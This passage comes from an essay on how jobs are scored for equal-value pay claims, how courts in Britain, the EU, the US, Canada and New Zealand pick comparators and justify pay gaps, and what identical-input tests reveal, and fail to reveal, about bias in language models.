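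The way evaluators collect information can introduce further errors. In the hotel study, workers answered questions about their own jobs, so men supplied almost all the information about the men's jobs and women supplied all of it about the women's jobs. If men and women describe similar demands differently, evaluators will score that as a difference between the jobs. Consultants who use BAS interview the responsible manager rather than the workers. They then review the scores, often with the chief executive and the head of human resources, to see whether the jobs are in a reasonable order. This review can catch mistakes, but it also lets senior managers restore the order they are used to.

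### The market objection

Some critics think better factors and more careful ratings cannot fix the method. The political scientist Steven Rhoads and the economist Mark Killingsworth argue that a job has no value apart from the wage that employers will pay and workers will accept. Wages respond to scarcity, which a points total does not measure. If a council can't find enough refuse collectors, it has to offer them more, even if librarians have the same score. If it then raises librarians' pay to match, it will have more applicants than posts and a reason to hire fewer librarians.

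Supporters of job evaluation reply that market wages can reflect discrimination. If employers keep women out of some occupations, more women compete for the remaining jobs and wages there fall. Those low wages are market prices, but they do not show that the work demands little. Lustenberger, in *Work of Equal Value Under the EU Pay Transparency Directive*, notes that the Directive's factors replace market rates in job comparisons. EIGE says market conditions may affect the pay an employer offers but should not affect the job's score. For example, a shortage of refuse collectors makes them more expensive to hire but does not change how demanding their work is.

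Employers also rank jobs for their own purposes. Vangeel and colleagues report that BAS's developers designed it to give employers more control over their wage structure, and that employers only later began using it to check for pay discrimination. The Cypriot hotel industry already had a collective agreement that placed every job on a pay scale. An employer that sets pay by ranking jobs has little basis for claiming that jobs cannot be ranked when someone asks whether the ranking is fair.

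This reply is enough to justify checking an employer's ranking for consistency, but it does not show that a points total measures a true value independent of the ranking. The critics are also right that a pay rise can affect hiring, though that objection concerns the cost of equal pay, not whether two jobs make similar demands.

### Value and similarity as contested constructs

Part of this dispute is about what "value" means. Jacobs and Wallach use the term "construct" for something that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from other measurements, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. A construct is "essentially contested" if people understand it in different and sometimes conflicting ways. Job value is contested in this way. An economist may mean what the market will pay, while an equal pay lawyer means the demands that the work makes.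 More data will not settle which of them is right, because they are trying to measure different things.

Jacobs and Wallach say the same about similarity between people, on which many AI fairness tests depend. They criticize computer scientists who assume that society can agree on a measure of similarity, or that a candidate's true quality is easy to observe. They argue that people should debate such choices openly as questions of value, because mathematical definitions make them harder for those affected to see and challenge. Job evaluation is somewhat more open to this kind of debate, since workers' representatives can read the factor plan and argue about the weights. In *Job evaluation issues*, the UK's Equal Opportunities Commission describes it as "in large part a social mechanism" for establishing agreed pay differences. Agreement gives a score legitimacy inside a company, but the score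 can still be biased.

Jacobs and Wallach therefore want researchers to test any measurement of a construct in several ways. One test is reliability, which requires the same input to give a similar result at different times. They describe a New York teacher whose score from a statistical model rose from 6 out of 100 to 96 in a year, an implausible change for someone with 26 years' experience. Validity is harder to establish. Researchers have to ask whether a measurement covers everything in the construct, whether it includes anything outside it, and what happens when people act on it. In job evaluation, those questions would reveal a missing subfactor for emotional effort, or scores that fall as the share of women in a job rises even when its demands stay the same.

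Researchers often compare a new measure with an established one, but this can mislead them if both have the same fault. Two tools that predict reoffending may give similar results because both use arrests as a record of crime. Similarly, a new job evaluation system may match an old one because both leave out the same work.

### Language models as evaluators

An employer could give a language model the job profile and the level definitions and ask it to choose a level for each subfactor. The model would be much cheaper than a committee and could score every job in a large company in an afternoon. It could also rate the same profile many times, so the employer could easily measure random variation and average it out.

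In a 2024 ILO working paper, Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands reported an early test of how closely such ratings follow human opinion. They asked GPT-4, a model now long out of date, to rate the prestige and social value of 580 occupations, and compared its ratings with those of survey respondents in the UK. The two sets were highly correlated, but GPT-4's ratings were higher overall, and many were far above or below the respondents', especially for newer digital jobs and stigmatized ones.

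Even perfect agreement with the public on job prestige would be weak evidence that a model could evaluate jobs fairly. Prestige is a general impression of a whole job, and the point-factor method exists partly because such impressions undervalue women's work. A model that reproduced them would match the public's ratings but also undervalue women's work.

More recently, *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* found that most of the models it tested proposed lower salaries for women than for men with identical résumés. Those models were proposing pay for individuals, whereas an employer could leave names and current pay out of a job profile. But a title such as "room-maid" still reveals who usually does the job, and a model may have learned roughly what that job pays. An employer could test for this by replacing the title with a neutral one, keeping the duties the same and checking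 whether any levels change.

If many employers used the same model, its errors would also spread further than a committee's. Committees in different companies make different mistakes, so a worker may find that another employer values her job more highly. A model that underrates emotional effort would do so in every company that used it. Changing the job title would not reveal that error if the model underrated emotional effort in all jobs. No rater, human or machine, can give points for work that the job profile omits.

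## How equal pay law chooses comparators and compares pay

Even when a woman's job scores as highly as a better-paid man's, a court hearing her equal pay claim must decide whether she may compare herself with him, whether her terms are worse than his, and whether her employer has a good enough reason for the difference. Judges developed their rules on these questions in pay disputes, and none of those rules governs the outputs of AI systems.

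Many of the leading cases are British. An employment tribunal hears a claim first. Appeals go to the Employment Appeal Tribunal, then the Court of Appeal and finally the Supreme Court, which replaced the House of Lords as the highest court in 2009.

### Who may be compared

Shop workers at the supermarket chain Asda, who are mostly women, want the same pay as the workers in its distribution depots, who are mostly men. British law requires a comparator to be a real person who works for the same employer or an associated one. If the comparator works at a different site, "common terms" must apply at both sites. Parliament did not define that phrase, and Asda argued that the depot workers were not valid comparators.

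The UK Supreme Court rejected the argument in *Asda Stores Ltd v Brierley and others* (2021). The employment tribunal had compared the shop workers' and depot workers' terms line by line. The Supreme Court held that this was the wrong comparison. It was also self-defeating, because the shop workers are complaining that their terms are different. A tribunal should ask whether the depot workers would keep substantially the same terms if they did their present jobs at the shop workers' site. The move need not be practical, so the tribunal can imagine a depot built next to the shop.

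The tribunal had found that the depot workers would keep their terms after the imaginary move, so the shop workers could use them as comparators. This test prevents an employer from blocking claims by putting women and men at separate sites. The threshold is low, and the Supreme Court told tribunals not to turn it into a long inquiry or use it to decide other parts of the claim.

EU law sometimes allows workers to compare their pay with that of another employer's workers, but only if a "single source" sets both. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied this limit in *Lawrence* (2002). A council in northern England had contracted out school cleaning and catering, and women working for the contractors compared their pay with that of the council's own employees. The court rejected the comparison because no single body was responsible for the difference or able to correct it. An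 employer can therefore prevent some comparisons by outsourcing the work.

Article 19 of the EU's Pay Transparency Directive now contains the single source rule. A source qualifies if it "stipulates the elements of pay relevant for the comparison of workers". The preamble gives as examples a statute, a pay agreement covering several employers, and a holding company that sets terms centrally for its businesses. The two workers need not have held their jobs at the same time, so a woman can compare her pay with that of a man who has left.

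The article also allows workers who have no real comparator to use other evidence, including statistics or a comparison with how the employer would have treated someone else in a comparable situation. According to the preamble, strictly requiring a real male comparator makes claims almost impossible in highly segregated work such as care. A care assistant in an all-female company could, for example, try to show that the company would have paid a man more. She would still need evidence, which may be scarce if the company has never hired a man for similar work.

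### What counts as the work

Britain's Equality Act 2010 recognizes three kinds of equal work. A woman's work may be "like" a man's, which is the equal-work standard. It may be "rated as equivalent" to his in a job evaluation study. If neither applies, her work may still be of equal value "in terms of the demands made" on her, judged by "factors such as effort, skill and decision-making". The words "such as" leave the list open, so a tribunal has to choose the factors as well as score the jobs on them.

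The tribunal needs an accurate description of both jobs before it can score them, and the job description in a contract may be misleading. In *Shields v Coomes* (1978), a bookmaker paid a man more than a woman for working behind the same betting shop counter because he was supposed to protect the shop from trouble, though he had never had to deal with any. The Court of Appeal held that this duty did not make his work different from hers.

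Tesco, another supermarket chain, relied on that case to argue that a tribunal should look at what each worker does in practice. In *Tesco Stores Ltd v Ms K Element & ors* (2026), the Court of Appeal said that practice and contractual duty both matter. An employee cannot change the job just by doing it differently; in an example from an earlier case, loafing during working hours does not become part of the job.

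Tesco's training manuals explain in great detail how thousands of shop and depot workers should do each task. The court allowed the tribunal to start from these manuals and depart from them only on strong evidence that the work was different. On 29 September 2026, the UK Supreme Court refused Tesco permission to appeal (*Tesco Stores Limited (Appellant) v Ms K Element and others (Respondents)*, 2026).

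These preliminary disputes take years. The Tesco claims began in 2018, and the tribunal's 2023 hearing on the facts about three roles lasted 36 days. The parties disagreed about hundreds or thousands of details, and often about whether a word in a job description was factual or evaluative. In May 2026, the Court of Appeal wrote that a final decision was "still a long way off", and no one has yet scored the jobs.

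### Whether the work is of equal value

In *Brierley and others v. Asda Stores Ltd* (2025), an employment tribunal held a 58-day hearing that compared 14 shop workers, chosen to represent the main roles, with 17 depot workers. Nine experts helped the tribunal: three independent, three for the claimants and three for Asda. The experts disagreed about which factors to use, how to define the levels and how to turn the scores into a decision on equal value.

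All the depot workers had the same job title, Warehouse Colleague, but their work varied widely. The least demanding job was picking cases of goods, and the most demanding was supervising a team. The tribunal reached these results:

| Shop role | Result |
|---|---|
| Section leader | Equal value to all 17 comparators |
| Shop warehouse worker | Equal value to some comparators, including a driver of a counter-balance truck |
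| Checkout worker | Equal value only to the case picker with the least demanding job |
| Personal shopper; shop assistant in edible grocery | Not equal value to any comparator |

The other nine shop workers also matched the case picker, and those with more demanding jobs matched more comparators.

Because the tribunal found the independent experts' scheme hard to apply, it mostly used the structure of the scheme that Asda's experts had designed. But it disagreed with many of their ratings and amended the scheme to make it fairer. Where none of the experts had assessed a demand reliably, the tribunal devised its own factor scheme or compared the jobs directly on that demand. Its results therefore depended on judgement at every stage, much like a workplace committee's, but both sides could challenge the reasoning.

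In 2026, the tribunal assessed other shop roles using 12 criteria, including problem-solving, physical demands and the effect on customer goodwill. According to Employee Benefits, a trade publication, it found that delivery drivers, security staff and shop assistants in pharmacies and petrol stations did work of equal value to that of certain depot workers, but that assistants in wine and beer departments did not.

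Canada's Supreme Court has considered how certain such a score must be. Federal law compares jobs on "the composite of the skill, effort and responsibility required", together with working conditions, which amounts to comparing total scores. In 1983, a union complained that Canada Post paid its clerical staff, who were mostly women, less than its postal operations staff, who were mostly men. A human rights tribunal upheld the complaint in 2005 but halved the compensation because it considered the evidence about the jobs only just reliable enough.

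Two lower courts overturned the award. One objection was that a tribunal could not make up for weak proof of discrimination by awarding half the money. In *Public Service Alliance of Canada v. Canada Post Corp.* (2011), the Supreme Court restored the tribunal's decision. It adopted the reasons of a dissenting appeal judge, who reasoned that the tribunal could be satisfied that the clerks were underpaid without knowing exactly by how much.

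### When the lower-paid work is worth more

A strict reading of "equal value" would exclude women whose work is worth more than a male comparator's. This happened to Mary Murphy and 28 other women who took apart, cleaned and reassembled telephones in a Dublin factory. They earned less than a male stores labourer who cleaned, collected and delivered equipment. An Irish equality officer rejected their claim on the ground that their work was of higher value than his.

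In *Mary Murphy and Others v Bord Telecom Eireann* (1988), the Court of Justice ruled that the equal pay principle covers women who are paid less than men for work of higher value. If an employer may not pay women less for work of equal value, it certainly may not do so when their work is of higher value. Otherwise, it could avoid the rule by giving women additional or heavier duties and continuing to pay them less.

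The comparison therefore works in one direction. If V is the value of a job and P is its pay, the rule requires a justification whenever

V(woman) ≥ V(man) and P(woman) < P(man)

and the same applies with the sexes reversed. The Asda section leader shows why the rule needs "at least equal" instead of "exactly equal". The depot jobs differed in how demanding they were, so her job could not have been exactly as demanding as every one of them.

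The rule does not require pay to rise in proportion to value. When the case returned to Ireland, the Labour Court awarded the women the same pay as the labourer, not more, in *An Bord Telecom Eireann and Irish Women Workers Branch*. The rule also does not help a woman whose job is worth slightly less than a man's but pays far less, unless the court treats the gap in value as insignificant.

### Whether the pay is equal

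Although job evaluation lets a high level of one demand offset a low level of another, equal pay law does not let a better term of employment offset a worse one. In the leading case, Julie Hayward, a cook in the canteen of the Cammell Laird shipyard, compared her pay with that of a painter, a joiner and an insulation engineer. A tribunal accepted that their work was of equal value. Her basic pay was lower than theirs, but some of her other conditions were better.

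Cammell Laird argued that Hayward's package as a whole was no worse than the men's. The Court of Appeal agreed, and would have changed nothing if her total remuneration, including sick pay and holidays, was worth as much as theirs. XpertHR's *Equal pay* reports that the House of Lords overturned that decision in 1988. The Lords ruled that each distinct term of her contract had to be at least as good as the corresponding term in a comparator's contract. She could also keep the terms that were already better, according to the case summary *Hayward v Cammell Laird Shipbuilders Ltd (No. 2)*.

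Suppose a cook earns 12 pounds an hour with 30 days' holiday, and a joiner earns 13 pounds with 25 days. Under a term-by-term comparison, the cook's pay rises to 13 pounds and she keeps her 30 days. The joiner could then use her as his comparator and claim 30 days too. Both would end up with a better contract than either started with. This may seem unfair to an employer that offered two balanced packages.

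Comparing contracts term by term makes unequal pay easier to spot, and it means the court does not have to price everything in the contract. Five extra days' holiday may be worth a lot to a parent and little to someone saving for a house. If an employer could offset holiday against wages, it could defend low basic pay by pointing to benefits that many women never asked for or used.

Judges still have to decide what counts as a single term. For example, a generous night premium can make up for low basic pay only if the two are part of the same term. BAILII's *S Brownbill & Others v St Helens & Knowsley Hospital NHS Trust* (2010) records that hospital workers brought this kind of question to the Employment Appeal Tribunal more than 20 years after *Hayward*.

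### Whether the employer can justify the difference

An employer can still defend unequal pay for work of equal value. In Britain, it has to show that a "material factor" explains the difference and that the factor is not direct sex discrimination. If the factor puts women at a particular disadvantage, the employer must also show that relying on it was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Cutting costs is not a legitimate aim by itself.

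Employers most often defend unequal pay by pointing to the labour market. The Court of Justice set limits on this defence in *Enderby v Frenchay Health Authority* (1993). Pamela Enderby was a speech therapist in the National Health Service, a profession made up almost entirely of women. She earned less than pharmacists, who were mostly men and whose work was of equal value. The employer said that the two professions had negotiated their pay separately and that it had to pay more to attract pharmacists.

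In *Dr Pamela Mary Enderby v Frenchay Health Authority*, the Court of Justice rejected separate bargaining as a sufficient justification because employers could otherwise avoid equal pay by negotiating with men and women separately. It accepted that a shortage of candidates could justify higher pay, but national courts had to decide "whether and to what extent" the shortage did so. A British appeal tribunal had held that the market could justify the whole gap if it explained some of it. The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that if the part of the gap due to the market could be measured, the market justified only that part. If pharmacists earned 4,000 pounds more and the shortage accounted for 1,500, the employer would have to justify the other 2,500 some other way.

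The Irish Labour Court had taken a stricter view in Murphy's case. The telephone company had based the women's pay on a mostly female grade in radio and television manufacturing, and the labourer's pay on mostly male grades in the civil service. The Labour Court held that copying two outside rates did not amount to "grounds other than sex", because the rates varied with the sex of the workers.

A dispute at the clothing retailer Next has tested the market defence more fully. More than 3,500 shop workers brought claims in 2018, and a tribunal accepted that their work was of equal value to that of warehouse workers. The shop workers were 77.5% women and the warehouse workers 52.8% men, according to Scottish Legal News' *Employment Appeal Tribunal allows Next's appeal against equal pay claims*. Basic pay was 92 pence an hour higher in the warehouses than in the shops.

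The tribunal compared 17 contract terms and in 2024 found seven unlawfully unequal, according to the law firm Linklaters. It accepted that Next had to pay market rates to recruit warehouse workers. But it reasoned that Next could have afforded to pay shop workers the same, so Next's real reason for paying them less was cost. Lewis Silkin's *Warehouse working* (2024) adds that the tribunal did not want market forces to become a "trump card", because this could preserve low pay that began with past discrimination.

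The Employment Appeal Tribunal reversed part of the decision in September 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Next successfully appeals equal pay ruling* (2026) sets out the results for each term:

| Contract term | Tribunal, 2024 | Appeal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic pay | Not justified | Justified |
| Unconsolidated awards (one-off payments not added to basic pay) | Not justified | Justified |
| Sunday premium | Not justified | Justified |
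| Long service awards | Not justified | Justified |
| Night premium | Not justified | Not justified |
| Overtime premium | Not justified | Not justified |
| Paid rest breaks | Not justified | Not justified |

The appeal judge, Mr Justice Bourne, held that the tribunal should have asked why Next paid warehouse workers more, not why it paid shop workers less. Next needed the higher rate to recruit and keep warehouse staff, and that reason did not apply in its shops. According to the judge's summary, reproduced in Employment Cases Update's *Next Retail Ltd v Thandi and others* (2026), Next did not have to justify leaving the shop workers' pay unchanged.

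This can be reconciled with *Enderby*, because the tribunal had found that Next could not have paid warehouse workers less without endangering the service. The market therefore explained the whole gap in basic pay. The judge also distinguished Next from an employer that pays warehouse workers more simply because others do, which is close to what the Irish telephone company did.

But the judge's question covers only half of the pay gap. If shop work is low-paid because employers have long undervalued work that women do, any retailer can recruit shop workers at that wage without having to explain why it is low. The shop workers' solicitors plan to appeal the ruling on basic pay.

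The same issue is now central to the Asda case. A hearing on Asda's reasons for the pay gap began in Manchester in November 2026 (Ingham, 2026, *More than 60,000 Asda workers begin final stage of £1.2bn equal pay*). The GMB union puts the gap at more than £3 an hour and the possible total payout at £1.2 billion. Asda can rely on the Next ruling, but it will need its own evidence that it had to pay depot rates to fill depot jobs.

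Under the EU Directive, once a worker shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it. An employer that has not met its pay transparency duties has to disprove discrimination even if the worker shows no such facts, unless the breach was minor and clearly unintentional.

### The American factor-by-factor test

The United States applies the same four factors much more narrowly. The Equal Pay Act of 1963 covers women and men in the same establishment whose jobs require "equal skill, effort, and responsibility" and are performed under "similar working conditions". Congress considered bills covering "comparable" work but chose "equal" instead. In *Corning Glass Works v. Brennan* (1974), the US Supreme Court explained that the four factors came from job evaluation plans already used in American industry.

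Those plans added the factors together, but the Act requires a match on each one, so the jobs of librarian and refuse collector would fail its test even if their totals were equal.

American judges apply this factor-by-factor test without a points scale. They require the jobs to be "substantially equal", not identical, and often begin by asking whether the jobs share a common core of tasks. If they do, the judge asks whether any additional duties make the jobs substantially different. The employer can defend a pay difference that is based on seniority, merit, the quantity or quality of production, or any other factor except sex.

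Some states go further. California requires equal pay for "substantially similar work, when viewed as a composite of skill, effort, and responsibility", performed under similar working conditions. The word "composite" suggests that more of one factor can partly make up for less of another, although the work must still be similar.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans sex discrimination in employment more generally, and women have used it to challenge pay differences between unequal jobs. In *County of Washington v. Gunther* (1981), the male guards at an Oregon jail supervised far more prisoners than the female guards, who also did clerical work. The women alleged that the county had judged their jobs to be worth about 95% as much as the men's but paid them only about 70% as much, while it paid the men the full amount it had judged their jobs to be worth.

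The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the guards could sue for intentional discrimination even though their jobs were not equal to the men's. It stressed that it was not endorsing "comparable worth", the American name for the equal-value principle. The guards' claim went beyond the European rule in that they did not need to show that their work was worth as much as the men's, because the county's own assessment suggested that it had deliberately underpaid them.

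A union tried to extend that reasoning in *AFSCME v. Washington* (1985). Washington State had commissioned a study in 1974 that scored jobs on knowledge and skills, mental demands, accountability and working conditions. Jobs held mostly by women paid about 20% less than jobs held mostly by men with similar scores. The union won at trial, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision.

The opinion, by Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, held that paying market wages did not prove intent to discriminate. "Neither law nor logic deems the free market system a suspect enterprise," he wrote. An employer did not have to adopt a study's results just because it had commissioned the study, and another study might produce different scores. Britain does almost the opposite and lets a worker rely on a job evaluation study that rated her job as equivalent to a man's. The American rule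 avoids discouraging employers from studying their pay, but it also lets them find a large gap and leave it in place.

The phrase "similarly situated in all material respects" comes from a claim about dismissal rather than pay. In *Lewis v. City of Union City* (2019), a Black policewoman lost her job after a doctor advised against exposing her to a Taser shock or pepper spray. She compared herself with two white male officers who had failed fitness tests and received more time to meet the requirement. A federal appeals court held that a comparator under Title VII must be similar in all material respects, but need not be nearly identical. Such a comparator will ordinarily have engaged in the same basic conduct, been subject to the same policy and supervisor, and had a similar work history.

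The court decided that the two men were not valid comparators, partly because the policies and physical conditions differed. The test leaves room for judgement about which respects are material, but it does not add them up, so a similarity in one cannot make up for a difference in another.

### New Zealand's 2025 restrictions

New Zealand once allowed unusually wide comparisons. In 2014, its Court of Appeal considered a claim by Kristine Bartlett, a care worker in a home for older people. Nearly all her colleagues were women, and the few men who did the same job earned similarly low rates. The court held that she could look outside her workplace and her industry for evidence of what the work would pay if women did not mostly do it.

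In May 2025, Parliament passed the Equal Pay Amendment Act, which restricted the choice of comparators. Claimants had to look first at their own employer, then at similar employers, and then within the same industry or sector. If they found no suitable comparator, the claim could not proceed. The Act raised the share of women an occupation needed to qualify from 60% to 70%, and the share had to have been that high for at least ten years. It also ended 33 existing claims, though workers could start again if they met the new conditions.

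The government reasonably argued that broad comparisons made it hard to tell whether discrimination or something else explained a pay difference. Two industries may pay differently because one is more profitable, and neither employer alone can correct a gap between them. The EU's single source rule excludes many such comparisons for the same reason.

The government also had a financial interest, because it funds much of the country's care, health and education work. Its 2025 budget counted about 12.8 billion New Zealand dollars in savings over four years. Most of the disadvantage from the narrower search falls on care workers, because women in these jobs may find no suitable male comparator in their industry. The EU Directive would let workers in that position use statistics or a hypothetical comparator instead.

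### The case for wide and narrow comparisons

Critics of equal-value claims have long objected that judges cannot reliably compare very different jobs. After Hayward's first victory in 1984, Lord Harris of High Cross asked in Parliament whether it might set an expensive precedent for "arbitrary comparisons" between "wholly dissimilar jobs" (Hansard, 1984). The minister replied that, under the rules, claims could succeed only where the pay difference was due to sex discrimination.

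The supermarket cases partly support the complaint about cost. Asda's shop workers began their claims in 2014 and still do not know whether they will be paid. A small employer could not afford a 58-day hearing with nine experts, and neither could a worker without a union or a large group of fellow claimants. An American court can reject a comparison between a checkout worker and a case picker much more quickly because their jobs are plainly different. American employers also gain certainty, since they can set wages for different jobs by supply and demand without defending each difference in court.

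A same-job rule gets that certainty by leaving most differences between women's and men's jobs out of the law. Under such a rule, Asda's checkout workers, like the council's meal supervisors, would have no better-paid comparator. Workers might still win a claim of intentional discrimination, but they rarely have evidence as clear as the Oregon county's own assessment.

Much of the cost also comes from evaluating jobs for the first time during a lawsuit. The tribunal in the Asda case had to choose factors, define levels and score jobs as they had existed years earlier, while each side's experts argued for a different answer. If an employer had scored its jobs in advance, as the EU Directive encourages, a court would have less to decide, but the dispute about market pay would remain. If the Next ruling stands, workers who prove their jobs are of equal value may still lose on basic pay, usually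 the most valuable term in the contract.

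## What identical-input tests of AI show and what they miss

Identical-input tests, which change only the group marker in a case, come from field experiments on employers. In 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported on fictitious résumés they had sent to employers in Boston and Chicago. Distinctively white names drew about 50% more callbacks than distinctively Black names, according to Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

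### How testers run the comparison

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) examined whether language models assess a patient's pain differently depending on race and sex. The study is a good example of identical-input testing because it guards against several errors that simpler tests miss.

The researchers asked the model to act as an emergency physician, rate a patient's pain from 0 to 10 and choose a class of painkiller. The prompt described a 38-year-old who had had pain in the side for three hours, had vomited twice and could not sit still. Only the patient's race and sex changed, in eight combinations. In a second version, the researchers replaced the stated race and sex with a name, such as Lakisha Washington or Greg Baker, because a model trained to be careful about race may answer differently when the prompt states it outright.

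A language model chooses its words partly at random, so one answer per patient is not enough. The researchers asked each question several times and compared every patient with a white man who had the same symptoms. For most models they could also give both versions the same seed, a number that controls the random choices. The result for a group g is an average difference:

D(g) = average of [y(case, g) − y(case, white man)]

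Here y is either the pain rating or a variable that equals 1 if the model recommends a strong opioid and 0 if it does not. The average is over all cases and repetitions.

The researchers then measured how often a model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same, which they call the noise floor. Ministral 3, a small model from Mistral, gave different opioid decisions in 17.1% of pairs of runs with the same prompt. When the researchers changed both the patient's identity and the random seed, the decisions differed in 18.8% of pairs. A reader who saw only the 18.8% figure might wrongly conclude that race and sex had changed almost a fifth of the decisions.

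Results from a single name can also be misleading. Google's Gemma 3 rated other patients' pain 0.13 points higher on average than Greg Baker's, but only 0.01 points higher than that of Todd Walsh, the other white man in the test. If the researchers had used only Greg Baker's name, they might have mistaken an effect of that name for a bias against white men.

Even the description of the symptoms can hide a bias. In a pilot, the template included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it every time. The copied numbers could not differ between groups, so the researchers removed the rating.

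### What recent tests have found

Young and Matthews ran the full test in November 2026 on 17 models, using six cases of their own and 50 that a clinician had written for an earlier study. They made 1,386 comparisons, and 25 were significant at the usual 5% level. With that many comparisons, some will look significant by chance. None remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Six remained significant after a weaker correction applied within each model, and all six favoured a Black patient.

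On the clinician's cases, no group's average pain rating differed from the white man's by more than 0.17 points. For opioids, the smaller first part of the study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, so it does not prove that the models treat patients equally. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same white man received the high opioid dose in 6% of one model's answers and 93% of another's.

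Tests of hiring show a change over time. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The two applicants in each pair differed only in name, and the model answered yes or no to a phone interview. Only pairs that received different answers affect the gap:

gap = (b − c) / n

In this formula, b is the number of pairs in which only the white-named applicant got a yes, c is the number in which only the Black-named applicant did, and n is the total number of pairs. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, the gap was (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. A field experiment at 108 large American companies had found a gap of 1.6 points.

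None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. After a correction for the number of models, seven favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and six showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' training first overcorrected the old bias and then moved closer to neutrality. The test measures only outputs, so it cannot confirm that explanation.

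A test on one task can miss most of the bias a model shows on another. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) asked four models, now about two years old, what salary a job applicant in Denver should request. They varied the applicant's stated sex, ethnicity or migrant status and collected 30 answers for each combination. Of 400 pairs of groups, 111 differed significantly, compared with about 20 expected by chance at a 5% threshold. The models often suggested substantially lower figures for women. When the researchers instead had the models take on such identities and answer multiple-choice exam questions, only 5 of 720 comparisons were significant.

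Free text is harder to compare than salaries. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues took real users' opening messages to ChatGPT and generated new replies under different names. They then asked a second model whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype.

Random variation can create such pairs too. Suppose ChatGPT suggests a teaching project half the time and an engineering project half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get teaching and the man engineering, and in another quarter the reverse will happen. The researchers therefore subtracted the reverse rate from the stereotyped rate, which gives zero in this example.

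For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% on a random sample of chats for every model tested, but it exceeded 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. The quality of replies did not differ significantly by gender or race. The second model's judgements of gender stereotypes correlated closely with people's (0.86), but the correlation was only 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and white users, so the results for race are weaker evidence.

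For *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Rickman made male and female versions of 617 care records of older people in London and had several models summarize them. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences. Google's Gemma, released in the same year, described men's health problems more often and more directly. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. One summary described an 84-year-old man as having a "complex medical history" and poor mobility, while the summary of the female version described her as independent "despite her limitations". A care manager who read both might give the man more help.

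### How much depends on the test's design

The same model can pass one identical-input test and fail another. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) covers job applications, loan applications, and emergency triage. According to Young and Matthews's summary of its results, none of 36 planned comparisons between names was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But switching between rating and ranking applicants had effects about as large as those of the names.

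The order of the candidates can have an even larger effect. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on pairs of equally qualified candidates. When the models had to choose one, all six favoured whichever candidate came first. The main test always listed the candidate from the more privileged group first, so a preference for the first candidate could look like a preference for that group. Averaged over both orders, the models' choices leaned towards the marginalized candidate.

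Testers must also choose how to signal the group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Young and Matthews compare first names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels. They report that different cues for the same group changed the models' responses in ways that only partly overlapped, and that even the direction of the apparent bias could depend on the cue. A test with names therefore measures how a model responds to those names, which may differ from how it responds to members of the group in general.

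Despite these problems, identical-input tests have a great advantage over observing real decisions because they can isolate the effect of one marker, such as a patient's sex. Young and Matthews cite a study of an emergency department in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid, although their pain scores were similar. The patients may have differed in ways the scores did not capture. A tester can rule out such differences by giving a model the same case with only the patient's sex changed, which is impossible with real patients. If the outputs differ by more than random variation, the marker caused the difference.

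The tester also doesn't need to know the right output. They can show that a model rates women's pain lower than men's without knowing how much pain either patient is in, just as a same-job rule can expose unequal pay without anyone deciding what the job is worth.

For the same reason, a model can pass the test by treating everyone badly. Llama 3.2, the smallest model in the pain study, gave patients of every race and sex identical pain ratings on the researchers' own six cases. On the clinician's cases, it recommended the high opioid dose in more than 90% of answers, while the clinician had chosen the low dose every time. Equal ratings are no evidence that the model's advice is sound, though some patients may need the higher dose.

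### When the marker should change the output

Sometimes a model should give different outputs to two cases that differ only in the group marker. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in software that detects abusive comments. In other cases, the difference is a fault. One such classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance, although neither sentence is abusive.

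The researchers proposed a rule to catch such faults:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

Here f(x) is the score for the original comment, f(x′) is the score after swapping one identity word for another, and ε is the largest difference the tester will accept. The rule concerns only the words in a text, so it is narrower than the causal definition of counterfactual fairness, which also accounts for how a person's group affects the rest of their case.

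If the rule applied to every pair, it would also require equal scores for "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". People often use the first as an insult but rarely the second. A classifier that gives both the same score will either miss the insult or flag a harmless remark. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and say testers should leave them out.

That requires someone to decide which pairs are asymmetric. As a rule of thumb, the researchers focused on comments that human raters had judged harmless, because swapping an identity word in a harmless comment seldom turns it into an attack. They also tried replacing every identity word with the same placeholder. A classifier trained this way automatically passes any test that swaps one identity word for another, but it can no longer tell the insult from the harmless phrase.

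Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that the field has neglected this problem. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. A model can score perfectly on such benchmarks by ignoring group membership, but it would then give wrong answers about the American military draft, which applies only to men, or about whether a synagogue may require its new director to be Jewish.

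Their own test consists of eight benchmarks with 2,000 questions each. In half the questions the correct answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Two scores summarize the results:

difference awareness = A / N

contextual awareness = A / (A + F)

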